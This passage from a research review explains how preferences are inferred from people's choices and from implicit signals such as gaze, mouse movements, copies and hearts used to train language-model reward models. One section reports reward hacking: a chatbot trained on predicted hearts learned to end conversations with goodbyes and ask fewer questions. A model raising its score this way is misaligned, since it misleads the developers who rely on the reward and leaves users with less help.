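| CLEA+VAE beat VAE | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Exploration therefore helped in 20 of 30 cases, mostly with videos and sounds. Dennler and colleagues suggest that the mixture works badly for head movements because gestures of fear and excitement use very similar joint angles. An autoencoder puts these gestures close together, while CLEA pushes them apart because people react to them differently. The difference was easy to see with videos, where the nearest neighbours of a map that someone had chosen to mean "searching" were other square pictures in the autoencoders and other maps in CLEA.

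The researchers also trained a reward model on each person's rankings directly from the raw videos, sounds and movements. It predicted 94% of choices between videos and 90% between sounds, a few points below CLEA+AE. For head movements, it predicted only 57%, compared with 97% for CLEA+AE. Ten rankings were too few to learn both what head movements have in common and which ones a person likes. The untrained network did about as well as CLEA on head movements, so the advantage probably came from fixing the features in advance, regardless of where they came from.

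### Exploring on other people's behalf

Participants in the first study often tried things that seemed unrelated to the signal they were designing, just to see what the robot could do. Dennler and colleagues argue that these tryouts still carried information about other people's preferences, since the features worked for a new group. This is plausible, but they tested all the tryouts together, without testing the seemingly unrelated ones separately. The new group and its task were also similar to the original ones. Both groups were mostly university students in their twenties, and the second group ranked behaviours that the researchers had picked for their closeness to the first group's final designs.

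Someone's later tryouts might be more informative than their earlier ones, because by then they know better what they want. To test this, the researchers gave each tryout a weight that rose steadily from the person's first to their last. Accuracy didn't change reliably, and the weighted versions did better in 23 of 45 simplicity comparisons, about what chance would produce. So whether people have made up their minds may not matter much for learning features.

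People who already know a robot well may not bother to explore it, which would leave CLEA with little to learn from. Even with good features, a system still has to find the behaviour a particular person wants. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) addresses how to search a space of behaviours for it.

### Mistaking a trial for a preference

Inferring people's rewards from their choices depends heavily on whether they already know what they want. The standard model of someone learning by trial and error is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A person repeatedly chooses among options, or *arms*, and finds out how good each one is only by trying it.

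Suppose a woman has two new recipes, a soup and a pie. The soup turns out well 80% of the time and the pie 40%, but she doesn't know which is better. She repeats a dish after a success and switches after a failure, a rule that researchers call *win-stay, lose-shift*. A recipe app records that she cooks the pie, then the soup twice, but not how the dishes turned out.

An app designed for settled preferences might use the Boltzmann formula to predict that she will pick her favourite 73% of the time. An app with the right model of her learning would ignore her first choice, which was a guess and so gives no evidence about either dish. It would infer from her switch to soup that the pie failed, which has a 60% chance if the soup is the better recipe and a 20% chance if the pie is. It would infer from her second soup that the first one succeeded, which has an 80% chance if the soup is better and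 a 40% chance if it isn't.

| What she has cooked | Chance that soup is better, assuming settled preferences | Chance that soup is better, assuming she is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | 27% | 50% |
| Pie, soup | 50% | 75% |
| Pie, soup, soup | 73% | 86% |

The first app counts the early trial of the pie as a vote for it, so a later choice of soup only cancels that vote. The second app learns most from the switch from pie to soup.

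Assuming that people learn can also be a mistake. A man who has always preferred soup to pie but sometimes wants a change might cook soup, then pie, then soup again. The first app estimates a 73% chance that he prefers soup. The second treats the pie as evidence that the soup had failed and the return to soup as evidence that the pie had failed, so its estimate is 50%.

Sometimes no model of learning can recover what a person would have liked. Say somebody has a reliable pasta dish and tries a curry that would usually be better, but it happens to turn out badly. If they always cook whatever has gone best so far, they never make the curry again, so their later choices contain no information about it, however many the app records.

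### Helping someone who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) asked what a robot could do for someone who is still finding out what they want. In each round, the person asks for an option, but the robot decides which one they get. The person then experiences the result, which the robot can't observe. For example, a robot helping someone arrange a desk could suggest an arrangement they would never have tried.

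If the person already knows what they want and asks for it more often than for anything else, the robot can provide whatever they ask for most, and its total number of mistakes will stay limited no matter how long it continues. The same strategy can fail forever with someone who is still learning what they like. If their first curry happens to be a bad one, they may ask for pasta from then on, and the robot will keep providing it, so they never find out that they would usually like curry more.

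Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this trap if the person most often asks for the option with the best average result so far. The robot provides every option occasionally, less often as time passes, and otherwise provides the one requested most often. The occasional curries give the person a fair idea of what curry is like, and their requests eventually reflect it.

The people who learn best alone aren't always the easiest to help. A person who follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. This is a poor strategy in the long run because the person abandons even the best option whenever it fails. But when each result is either good or bad, a robot helping this person can infer the last result exactly from their next request. The robot can then explore as efficiently as if it had observed the results itself.

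The researchers tested this on simulated people, who each chose among four options for 50 rounds. In the table, the inference score measures how much weight the robot gives to the true rewards after watching five choices. A robot that has watched nothing scores 0. The last two columns show how much a robot's help raised or lowered the total reward over the 50 rounds.

| How the simulated person chose | Inference score: right model | Inference score: assuming settled | Help: right model | Help: assuming settled |
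|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% of choices random | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favouring uncertain options, with noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, a robot that assumed settled preferences had a worse estimate of those preferences after watching than before. Its help also made four of the five worse off. The exception was the learner that favours uncertain options, the only one of the five that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how much harm the assumption would do with real people.

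Assuming the wrong kind of learning could do as much harm. The person in the first row lost about 2.2 points when the robot treated them as the person in the third or fourth. But a robot trained to help the person in the first row also helped those in the next three rows and even someone with settled preferences, though sometimes only slightly. Training for the first person is therefore a safer default than assuming everyone knows what they want.

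In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act. It learned to try every option on the person's behalf, then watch what they chose, and then provide what seemed best. A recommender could similarly show a new user a wide variety before giving their choices much weight. Real people may also have biases that these learners lack. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risky options, whose refusal to try something might otherwise be mistaken for dislike.

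### When a change of behaviour reveals more

Learners can sometimes reveal more than people who know what they want. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but each sometimes produces the wrong fruit. An observer sees which button a person presses and which fruit comes out.

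Someone who knows how the buttons work tends to press the one for the fruit they prefer. If that fruit is worth one point more to them and β is 2, they press its button 88% of the time when the buttons are reliable. When the buttons produce the wrong fruit 40% of the time, the choice matters less, and they press it 60% of the time. At a 50% error rate the buttons are equivalent, so we can't infer the person's preference from their presses.

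A learner doesn't know at first what the buttons do, so their first press reveals nothing about what they want. But if they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably like apples, and if they switch, they probably don't. This works even when the buttons don't affect which fruit comes out, because the learner is reacting to the fruit they got. Giles and Chan found that a learner's choices revealed more than those of someone who already knew what the buttons did when the buttons were unreliable, and less when they worked well.

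They then simulated people crossing a five-by-five grid with two rewards of unknown size. There were 25 possible combinations of rewards, so an observer started by giving each a 4% probability. After 181 journeys, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled person gave the true rewards a probability barely above 4%. An observer who mistook a settled person for a learner did about as badly. Observers did better when they knew the person was learning but were moderately wrong about how the learning worked. They often still gave the true rewards a probability of 20% or more.

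Observers who wrongly assumed settled preferences did worst on the earliest journeys and improved as the learner settled down. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common approach of letting people practise before researchers record their choices. The equivalent for a browsing log would be to discount someone's first sessions with an unfamiliar subject. That avoids the worst misreadings but also discards the switches that a good model of learning could use.

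### Learning from improvement

The methods so far depend on knowing how a person learns. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, tried to use only the weaker assumption that the person gets better over time. In their example, Bob watches Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob can't understand the explanation, but he can see which moves Alice gives up and which she comes to favour. He might work out the aim of the game from how her play improves, and end up playing better than she does.

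To make this precise, they assume that each time a learner updates their behaviour, the new probability of an action in a given situation follows a version of the Boltzmann formula:

new probability of action a ∝ exp(Q(a) / α)

Here Q(a) is the total reward the learner can expect if they take action a now and then carry on as before, including a small bonus for staying unpredictable. α sets how random their choices are. An observer who knows the old behaviour, the new behaviour and the effects of each action can infer the reward. The inferred reward may differ from the true one, but only in ways that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

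In a small grid world, one update raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer that knew the learner's exact behaviour before and after the update inferred a reward that led to a score of 5.68, the best possible. Observers with only samples of the learner's behaviour still outscored three of the four kinds of learner. Observers also outscored the learner in three of four simulated robot tasks, but failed badly with a one-legged hopping robot. The robot often fell over early in training, and the observer may have mistaken falling for the learner's goal.

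These learners were all programs, and later methods in this line often assume even more about them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), for example, assumes that the learner improves by small steps of a known size. Nobody knows that step size for a person browsing kitchens. People's browsing also may not improve as it goes on. Someone may find the right sofa in ten minutes and spend the next hour looking at worse ones.

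### Following beliefs as they change

Jacq and colleagues tried to infer the reward that the learner was heading towards. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) also tried to infer what the person believed at each point along the way. In a *contextual bandit*, the options change from one choice to the next, and the person judges them by their features. An observer sees the options and the choices, but not the results or the person's beliefs. From these, the observer tries to reconstruct how much weight the person gave each feature at each moment.

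They applied this to American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. For each available liver, the options were the patients on the waiting list, each described by eight features such as age and blood test results. In 2000, INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was among the features with the least influence on who received a liver. Its influence rose during the following decade, fell towards the end of it and rose again after 2015. These changes match the history of transplant policy, although the method had no information about it. In 2002, doctors began to use a score that relies heavily on INR. They then made more and more exceptions to it, until a cap on exceptions took effect in 2015.

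The match suggests that the method can detect real changes in how people choose. It doesn't show that doctors had learned something about livers, since they may have been following new rules. Hüyük and colleagues warn that the method is meant to describe how people effectively behave, not to identify their real intentions. Similarly, a cook who starts choosing quicker recipes may have discovered that she likes simple food, or she may have less time to cook because she has a new baby.

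To measure accuracy, the researchers kept the real patients but simulated the people choosing among them. The table shows the average error in the estimated beliefs for four kinds of chooser.

| Simulated chooser | Assuming settled preferences | Assuming Bayesian learning | Assuming only gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything from the start | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule while exploring | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
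| Learns everything at one moment | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Assuming that the chooser was learning in some way helped most when the assumption matched how the chooser learned, and made little difference for the chooser who partly forgot. It also seemed to help with the chooser who had nothing to learn, but in that case the results from assuming settled preferences varied widely, and there were only five runs.

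Two simpler ways to handle change did badly. One divided the records into five periods and inferred fixed preferences separately for each. Its errors were larger than those from analyzing the whole history together, because each period had less data. An app that discards data older than a month would have the same problem. The other method assumed that later choices lead to better results than earlier ones. Its errors were larger than those from assuming that all eight features mattered equally, because the patients changed as well as the choosers. If later patients are sicker, their results can be worse even when the decisions are better.

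### What a good chooser doesn't reveal

All of these methods rely on people sometimes choosing things that aren't the best for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much depends on this. They consider a recommender that suggests films to someone still discovering that they like thrillers.

They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, someone whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option just by guessing that it's whatever the person chose last. The observer's total loss from these guesses exceeds the learner's by at most about one bad choice.

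But nothing else about the person's preferences is identifiable in general. Suppose somebody watches thrillers every night from the beginning. They may love thrillers and hate everything else, or they may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. Both are consistent with no regret, and observing the person for another ten years wouldn't tell them apart. The recommender would therefore have no basis for choosing what to offer if the thrillers ran out.

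The observer can learn more from somebody who keeps choosing lesser options at rates that reflect how much each is worth to them, as in the Boltzmann formula. If β is 1 and a person settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then thrillers are worth ln(60/30), or 0.69 points, more to them than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10), or 1.10 points, more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who counts choices in this way approaches the true differences, provided the person's own estimates improve fast enough for later choices to outweigh the early mistakes. The guarantee is weakest for options the person rarely chooses.

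The Boltzmann formula is a convenient assumption, and real people may not keep sampling westerns at a steady 10%. Someone who becomes good at choosing may stop trying anything but their favorite, and the only evidence about their second and third choices will then come from the weeks when they were still exploring.

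## Have clicks, mouse movements and gaze improved reward models for language models?

Language models learn to write by predicting text, but that alone doesn't teach them which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The comparisons are expensive and often come from paid annotators instead of the people who use the chatbot. Several research groups have tried to supplement or replace these comparisons with data on what people do while they read.

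### Predicting which answer a reader prefers

Chang and colleagues made their webcam recordings of people reading chatbot answers in order to train reward models. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks completed by 59 paid online workers. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. About ten times a second, the website recorded where the cursor was and roughly where the worker was looking.

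In 695 of the tasks, the worker saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which was better. Chang and colleagues tried to predict these choices from the recordings. For each answer, they calculated how long the worker's gaze stayed on it, how far through it the worker got, and the gaze's average position in the text during each of 20 equal slices of time. They did the same for the cursor and also included the lengths of the question and the answers. They then trained a *random forest*, which averages the votes of many small decision trees, on these features.

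The forest predicted 64% of choices correctly, while models given only the text predicted about 55%, barely better than chance. The most useful features included reading time and how far the worker read, since people tended to finish answers they liked.

The 55% is less of a failure than it seems, because people aren't much better at predicting each other. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from an older dataset. The new judges' choices matched those of the original annotators only 59% of the time. A model that reads only the text can learn what people generally prefer, but cursor movements come from the particular person who is choosing. Where tastes differ, they can therefore add information that isn't in the text.

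However, the 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues had far more features than they needed (80 from the time slices alone), so they trained a first forest on all the data and kept the 50 features that contributed most to its predictions. That data included the choices they later used for testing, so they may have kept some features only because those features happened to match the test choices. With all the features, accuracy was 61%, which is still better than the text models, but by about five points instead of nine.

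The recordings may also contain clues that an ordinary chat would lack, because the workers had to answer a preference question. The question was below the answers, so the cursor's path to it, or a last look at the favourite answer while deciding, could reveal the choice. Many of the timing features have two versions, one of which includes the time the worker spent answering this question or typing the next query.

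The workers also had to judge every answer before they could ask another question. They chose their own topics, as in open-ended exploration, but they knew while reading that they would have to assess the answer. In Ten and colleagues' game with cartoon monsters, telling people to expect a test changed where they spent their time. People who read for their own purposes may stop as soon as they have what they need, which would make reading to the end a poorer sign that they liked the answer.

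### From better predictions to better answers

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers. Then they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate step of scoring new answers and trains directly on pairs. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

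loss = −log σ(0.1 · [change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer])

where each change is measured from the model before DPO. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Chang and colleagues used a variant that gives more weight to pairs where the reward model is confident, and they added a term that keeps the preferred answer itself from becoming less likely.

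To see whether this helped, they had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate answers from before and after DPO on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain in rating over 300 questions and eight models. The standard error is about 0.05 in each row.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting workers' choices | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, text only | 55% | 0.12 |
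| Small language model, text and selected features | 59% | 0.20 |
| Forest without mouse features | 61% | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze features | 63% | 0.35 |
| Forest with all selected features | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The forest without gaze produced the largest gain, although the forest with gaze was the most accurate. Their accuracy differed by only about ten pairs out of 695, so their ranking on accuracy means little. The gain from the forest with gaze was also too close to the gain from text alone to tell the two apart. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest with gaze learned noise from the webcam. On long answers, it helped slightly less than the text model, while the forest without gaze helped most. The researchers think this is because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

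The last row is surprising because the forests were trained to predict the workers' choices, yet the choices themselves produced one of the smallest gains. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence information. A worker's choice counts the same whether the worker was sure or guessing, so they had to use ordinary DPO for it. If they are right, much of the benefit of mouse data may come from identifying clear-cut pairs rather than from learning what people prefer. Alternatively, the forests' choices may have happened to suit GPT-4.1-mini better than the workers' choices did. Asking the workers how sure they were, and weighting their choices accordingly, would help to separate these explanations.

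The human evaluation was small. Pairs of workers compared answers to 30 questions from a single model, Llama 3.2 3B. After training on the forest with all selected features, they rated the new answer higher overall in 37% of judgements and the old one higher in 15%. After training on text alone, they rated the new answer higher in 25% and the old one higher in 32%. These ratings favour implicit feedback, but GPT-4.1-mini's scores on all 300 questions showed a larger gain for the same model from text (0.54) than from the forest (0.38), so the workers' ratings may depend on which 30 questions they saw. The workers didn't rate the version without gaze, which had produced the largest average gain.

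These forests are also less practical for training, because they need a recording of somebody reading each answer. A standard reward model can score an answer that nobody has read, so developers can use it on millions of new answers during training. With the forests, each new round of training would require showing fresh answers to users and recording their mouse movements.

### Reading further and reading slowly

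The studies so far treat longer reading as a sign of liking, but whether it is one depends on what "longer" means. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of each answer and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse as they read, which gives a finer record of reading than ordinary cursor movements. People skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. They seemed to give up early on an answer they had decided against, then check the other one before submitting.

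Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found a difference in the opposite direction in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. They tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of answers one after the other. Readers spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, and their eyes stopped more often per word. Word length can't explain this, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally slow people down. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. "Preferred" refers to the ratings that came with the answers, not to the readers' own choices.

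Both findings can be true. Suppose someone reads 60 words of a muddled answer at 0.5 seconds per word before giving up, and reads all 150 words of a clear answer at 0.4 seconds per word. They spend more time per word on the muddled answer, but twice as much total time on the clear one (60 seconds against 30). A reward model that treated reading time as a sign of liking would favour muddled writing if it used time per word, and long answers if it used total time.

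Slow reading may be better evidence of doubt. In de Langis and colleagues' data, pairs of people who disagreed about an answer read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315). People who went back and forth between the two answers also disagreed more often with others. But going back to check something was more common among people who agreed, so rereading alone isn't a sign of confusion.

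*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for images. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and they reported their confidence after each choice. Their gaze switched between the images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times per second) than when they were confident (0.31). Predicting whether a choice was confident or unsure from the number of switches was 66% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing "unsure" and 58% for using response time.

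The same recordings predicted the choices themselves with 75% accuracy, but the last look alone gave 76%. Without the last look, accuracy fell to 68%. People looked at the chosen image for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, in trials that lasted 11 seconds on average. Mullett and Stewart's simulations showed that the final look tends to be at the chosen option even when people's eyes move at random. The pattern also depends on people making a choice, which someone who is just browsing may never do.

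These results suggest that developers could make more modest use of reading behaviour, to decide how much to trust each explicit comparison they already have. This would supply the confidence that Chang and colleagues found missing from their workers' choices.

### Gaze that nobody produced

Eye trackers are too rare for most developers to collect gaze data at scale, so Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used synthetic gaze in *Seeing Eye to AI*. For existing pairs of chatbot answers, they used programs to estimate how long a typical reader would look at each word, then gave a reward model these estimates along with the text.

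Adding the estimates improved the reward models. For a model built on a version of Meta's Llama 3, the best way of adding them raised accuracy from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of comparisons, OASST1, and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another, HelpSteer2. Every other way of adding them also raised this model's accuracy. The largest gain was on a general test of reward models, where a model built on Mistral 7B went from 41% to 60%, but 41% is worse than guessing.

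It is tempting to conclude that gaze reveals preferences, but nobody's gaze was involved. If x is the text of two answers and the program calculates its gaze estimates g from x, then

P(reader prefers A | x, g) = P(reader prefers A | x)

because anyone who has the text could calculate g. The estimates can't contain anything about a particular reader. They can only make patterns in the text easier for the model to find, which may matter a great deal when it has about 6,000 pairs to learn from. A program that predicts reading times presumably detects rare words and awkward sentences, for example. Giving the reward model other facts about each word, such as its length and how common it is, would show whether the link with eye movements matters at all.

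There is some reason to doubt that synthetic gaze reflects readers' preferences. In a later laboratory study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues applied one of the same programs to the answers their 24 participants read. When the annotators were unanimous, the real recordings differed clearly between preferred and rejected answers, but the synthetic ones did not. The program had been trained on ordinary reading of about 800 sentences, not on people judging chatbots. *Seeing Eye to AI* also did not test whether a language model trained with its reward model would give better answers.

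### Liking an answer and acting on it

Most users don't have an eye tracker, but all of them can copy an answer, share it or do neither. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, developed a method called *ImplicitRM* for learning from such actions. The team includes researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, and their running example is copying. They assume that the log records a copy only if the user both likes the answer and is ready to act on it:

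Y = Y\* · T

Here Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y\* is 1 if they like it, and T is 1 if they would copy an answer they liked. Someone who asks how long to roast a chicken may like the answer "ninety minutes" but not copy it, because they can remember it. They would probably copy a good shopping list. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore learn to score shopping lists above cooking times.

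The formula has the same form as the examination hypothesis in web search, except that readiness to act replaces looking. Search companies can estimate how often people look at each rank by moving results around. A single chatbot answer has no rank to change, so ImplicitRM tries to learn both parts of the formula from the copies.

It divides answers into four hidden groups. Suppose a user has a 60% chance (p) of liking a certain kind of answer and a 20% chance (t) of being ready to act.

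| Group | Liked | Ready to act | Copied | Share of all answers | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12% | – |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 8% | 9% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 48% | 55% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 32% | 36% |

Users copy only 12% of these answers, but they like more than half of those they leave uncopied. ImplicitRM therefore counts an uncopied answer as partly liked. It gives each answer a weight w, the probability that the user liked it given what the log shows. For a copied answer, w is 1. For an uncopied one,

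w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

which is 0.55 in the example. One neural network estimates p by reducing the loss

loss = −[w · log p + (1 − w) · log(1 − p)]

and another estimates t in the same way, using the probability that the user was ready to act. The method goes back and forth between calculating the weights from the current estimates and using the weights to improve the estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss for p is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew which answers people liked. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are already correct, and the method calculates those probabilities from p and t, which it is still trying to learn.

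Suppose the method had started from the opposite guess, that users like 20% of these answers and are ready to act on 60%. It would again expect 12% of answers to be copied. It would then count only 9% of the uncopied answers as liked, and adding the copied ones gives 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.09, or 20% liked in all, the same as the guess. Starting from the original guess likewise gives back 60%, which is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.55. The copies fit both guesses equally well, and more copies wouldn't help. The two networks receive the same description of each answer and have mirror-image losses, so nothing in the log even justifies calling one of them "liking". Researchers have proved that this problem also arises in more general forms.

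Separating liking from readiness to act requires an assumption or another type of data besides copies. For example, if users were equally likely to copy any answer they liked, and some kinds of answer pleased everybody, then the highest copy rate would show how often users copy answers they like. Alternatively, if an app asked a random sample of users whether they liked an answer and all of them replied, their replies would give p directly.

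### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

Wang and colleagues had no data on real copying, so they simulated it using three public datasets of answers rated by people or AI models, with the ratings in each split into liked and disliked. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained (R²). The naive model in the table treats every uncopied answer as disliked. The middle column shows the best result from the other correction methods they tried.

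| Dataset | Naive model | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three, but older methods achieved most of the same improvement over the naive model. Those methods use *positive–unlabelled learning*, which treats missing feedback as unknown instead of negative. They usually assume that people are equally likely to act on anything they like. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for chatbots, as it does in the chicken and shopping list examples.

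Their simulation didn't really test that. Simulated users were always ready to act on an answer they liked, and were ready half the time to act on one they disliked. The researchers then hid copies at random until a chosen share remained, so every liked answer had the same chance of a recorded copy, whatever it was about, as the older methods assume. The simulation also made acting depend on liking, although the derivation of ImplicitRM assumes that the two are independent given the text.

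The method also used more information than the copies. By default, its networks took each answer's input from an existing reward model, and that input probably already separated good answers from bad ones fairly well. The naive model had the same input, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with real logs can't conclude from it that copies alone would be enough. ImplicitRM also did well when the researchers replaced that reward model with general language models such as Qwen3.

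The naive model fell further behind as copying became rarer. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead was about 0.10 when 90% of the liked answers were logged as copied and about 0.65 when 10% were. Real rates can be much lower. In Meta's data, users put a heart on only one in a thousand chatbot messages. If they like half the messages, they act on 0.2% of what they like, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in the simulation. People also sometimes copy answers they don't like, such as wrong ones they want to correct or show a friend. Wang and colleagues leave such noise to future work.

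Finally, they used the reward models to make language models safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 93% of the answers safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% for the naive model and 91% for the best alternative. This shows that a better reward model can lead to a better language model. But the "liked" answers in this experiment were the ones labeled less harmful in the dataset. Real users who ask for help with something harmful may well copy the answers that a safety rater would mark down.

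### Training a chatbot on real users' hearts

Han and colleagues report that Meta trained a reward model on real user reactions to predict whether a message from its chatbot would get a heart. Most of the training messages had no heart, and these counted as negative examples. In ImplicitRM's terms, this is the naive approach, which predicts the probability that a user likes a message multiplied by the probability that they act on it.

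The team built a training set of a million examples and made sure that 10% were hearted messages. Before relying on the model, they tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The model's average score for each version correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were associated with a slightly higher chance that new users would still be active in their second week.

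The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to maximize helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts together. They made three versions with different weights on hearts and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
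| Messages with "bye" per 100,000 | 720 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The 28% rise is solid, but the 9.7% rise is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Answers became more cheerful but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, since people often gave one as they left. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to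 measure.

The distinction between liking and acting suggests why it happened. A goodbye comes when people are inclined to leave a heart, even if they don't like the message more than others. If the reward is the product of liking and acting, a chatbot can raise it by increasing either one. The high correlation across ten earlier versions didn't reveal this problem because none of them had been trained to score well on the heart model.

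The 16% drop in the helpfulness score doesn't prove that users found the answers less useful, because the score came from another reward model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' comparisons. Users may care more about warmth than those annotators did. But Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and users can't reward accuracy they can't check. The team preferred the version with the smaller weight, and used the separate safety reward to offset the heart model's tendency to score proper refusals too low.

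A different signal can push a chatbot the other way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an earlier reward model for the chatbot company Chai. The researchers trained it on 50 million partial conversations, using how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for a new answer, and any star ratings. The chatbot wrote several answers, and the reward model picked one to show. The researchers judged it by whether conversations got longer and whether new users came back. This measure would favour a question that keeps somebody talking over a cheerful goodbye. Two companies could therefore train on real users' behaviour and get chatbots with opposite habits, even if their users want the same things.

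### Using what people write next

Hearting or copying an answer reveals little about what was good or bad in it, but users sometimes explain this in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a method that uses the content of complaints. If someone asks for more detail, the researchers have a model write a more detailed answer and train on that as the reply to the original question. This avoids guessing the person's reasons from a score. The paper's full title nevertheless describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

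*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does without a separate reward model. The researchers show a language model the user's follow-up message and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its earlier answer. They compare this with the original probability:

signal for a word = log P(word | conversation, follow-up) − log P(word | conversation)

In one example, a user complains, "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the first word of a long explanation from 50% to 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the complaint, but it can identify the words that caused the problem, which a heart or a long look cannot. It provides no training signal when users give up on an answer and close the app without replying.

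## Can goals be separated from habits of attention?

What people do on a screen depends on what they want and on their habits, such as reading from the top, stopping early or opening whatever has the brightest photograph. A log records only the combined result. ImplicitRM encountered one version of this problem, since data on what users copied wasn't enough to distinguish liking an answer from being ready to copy it. The problem is much more general, and collecting more of the same data doesn't solve it.

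### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R, which is what the person wants. The other is a *planner* p, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including the person's biases, false beliefs and habits of attention. Together they produce the behaviour:

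behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees the behaviour and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose a recipe app shows a man two dishes at a time. He always opens cake over soup or lentils, and soup over lentils. Each row of the table explains all his clicks.

| How he chooses | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Opens the dish he wants more | Cake most, lentils least |
| Opens the dish he wants less | Lentils most, cake least |
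| Follows fixed habits, whatever he wants | Anything |

The third explanation works with any reward function, because a planner that ignores what he wants can produce any behaviour. His clicks therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant does on his behalf, the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits his clicks.

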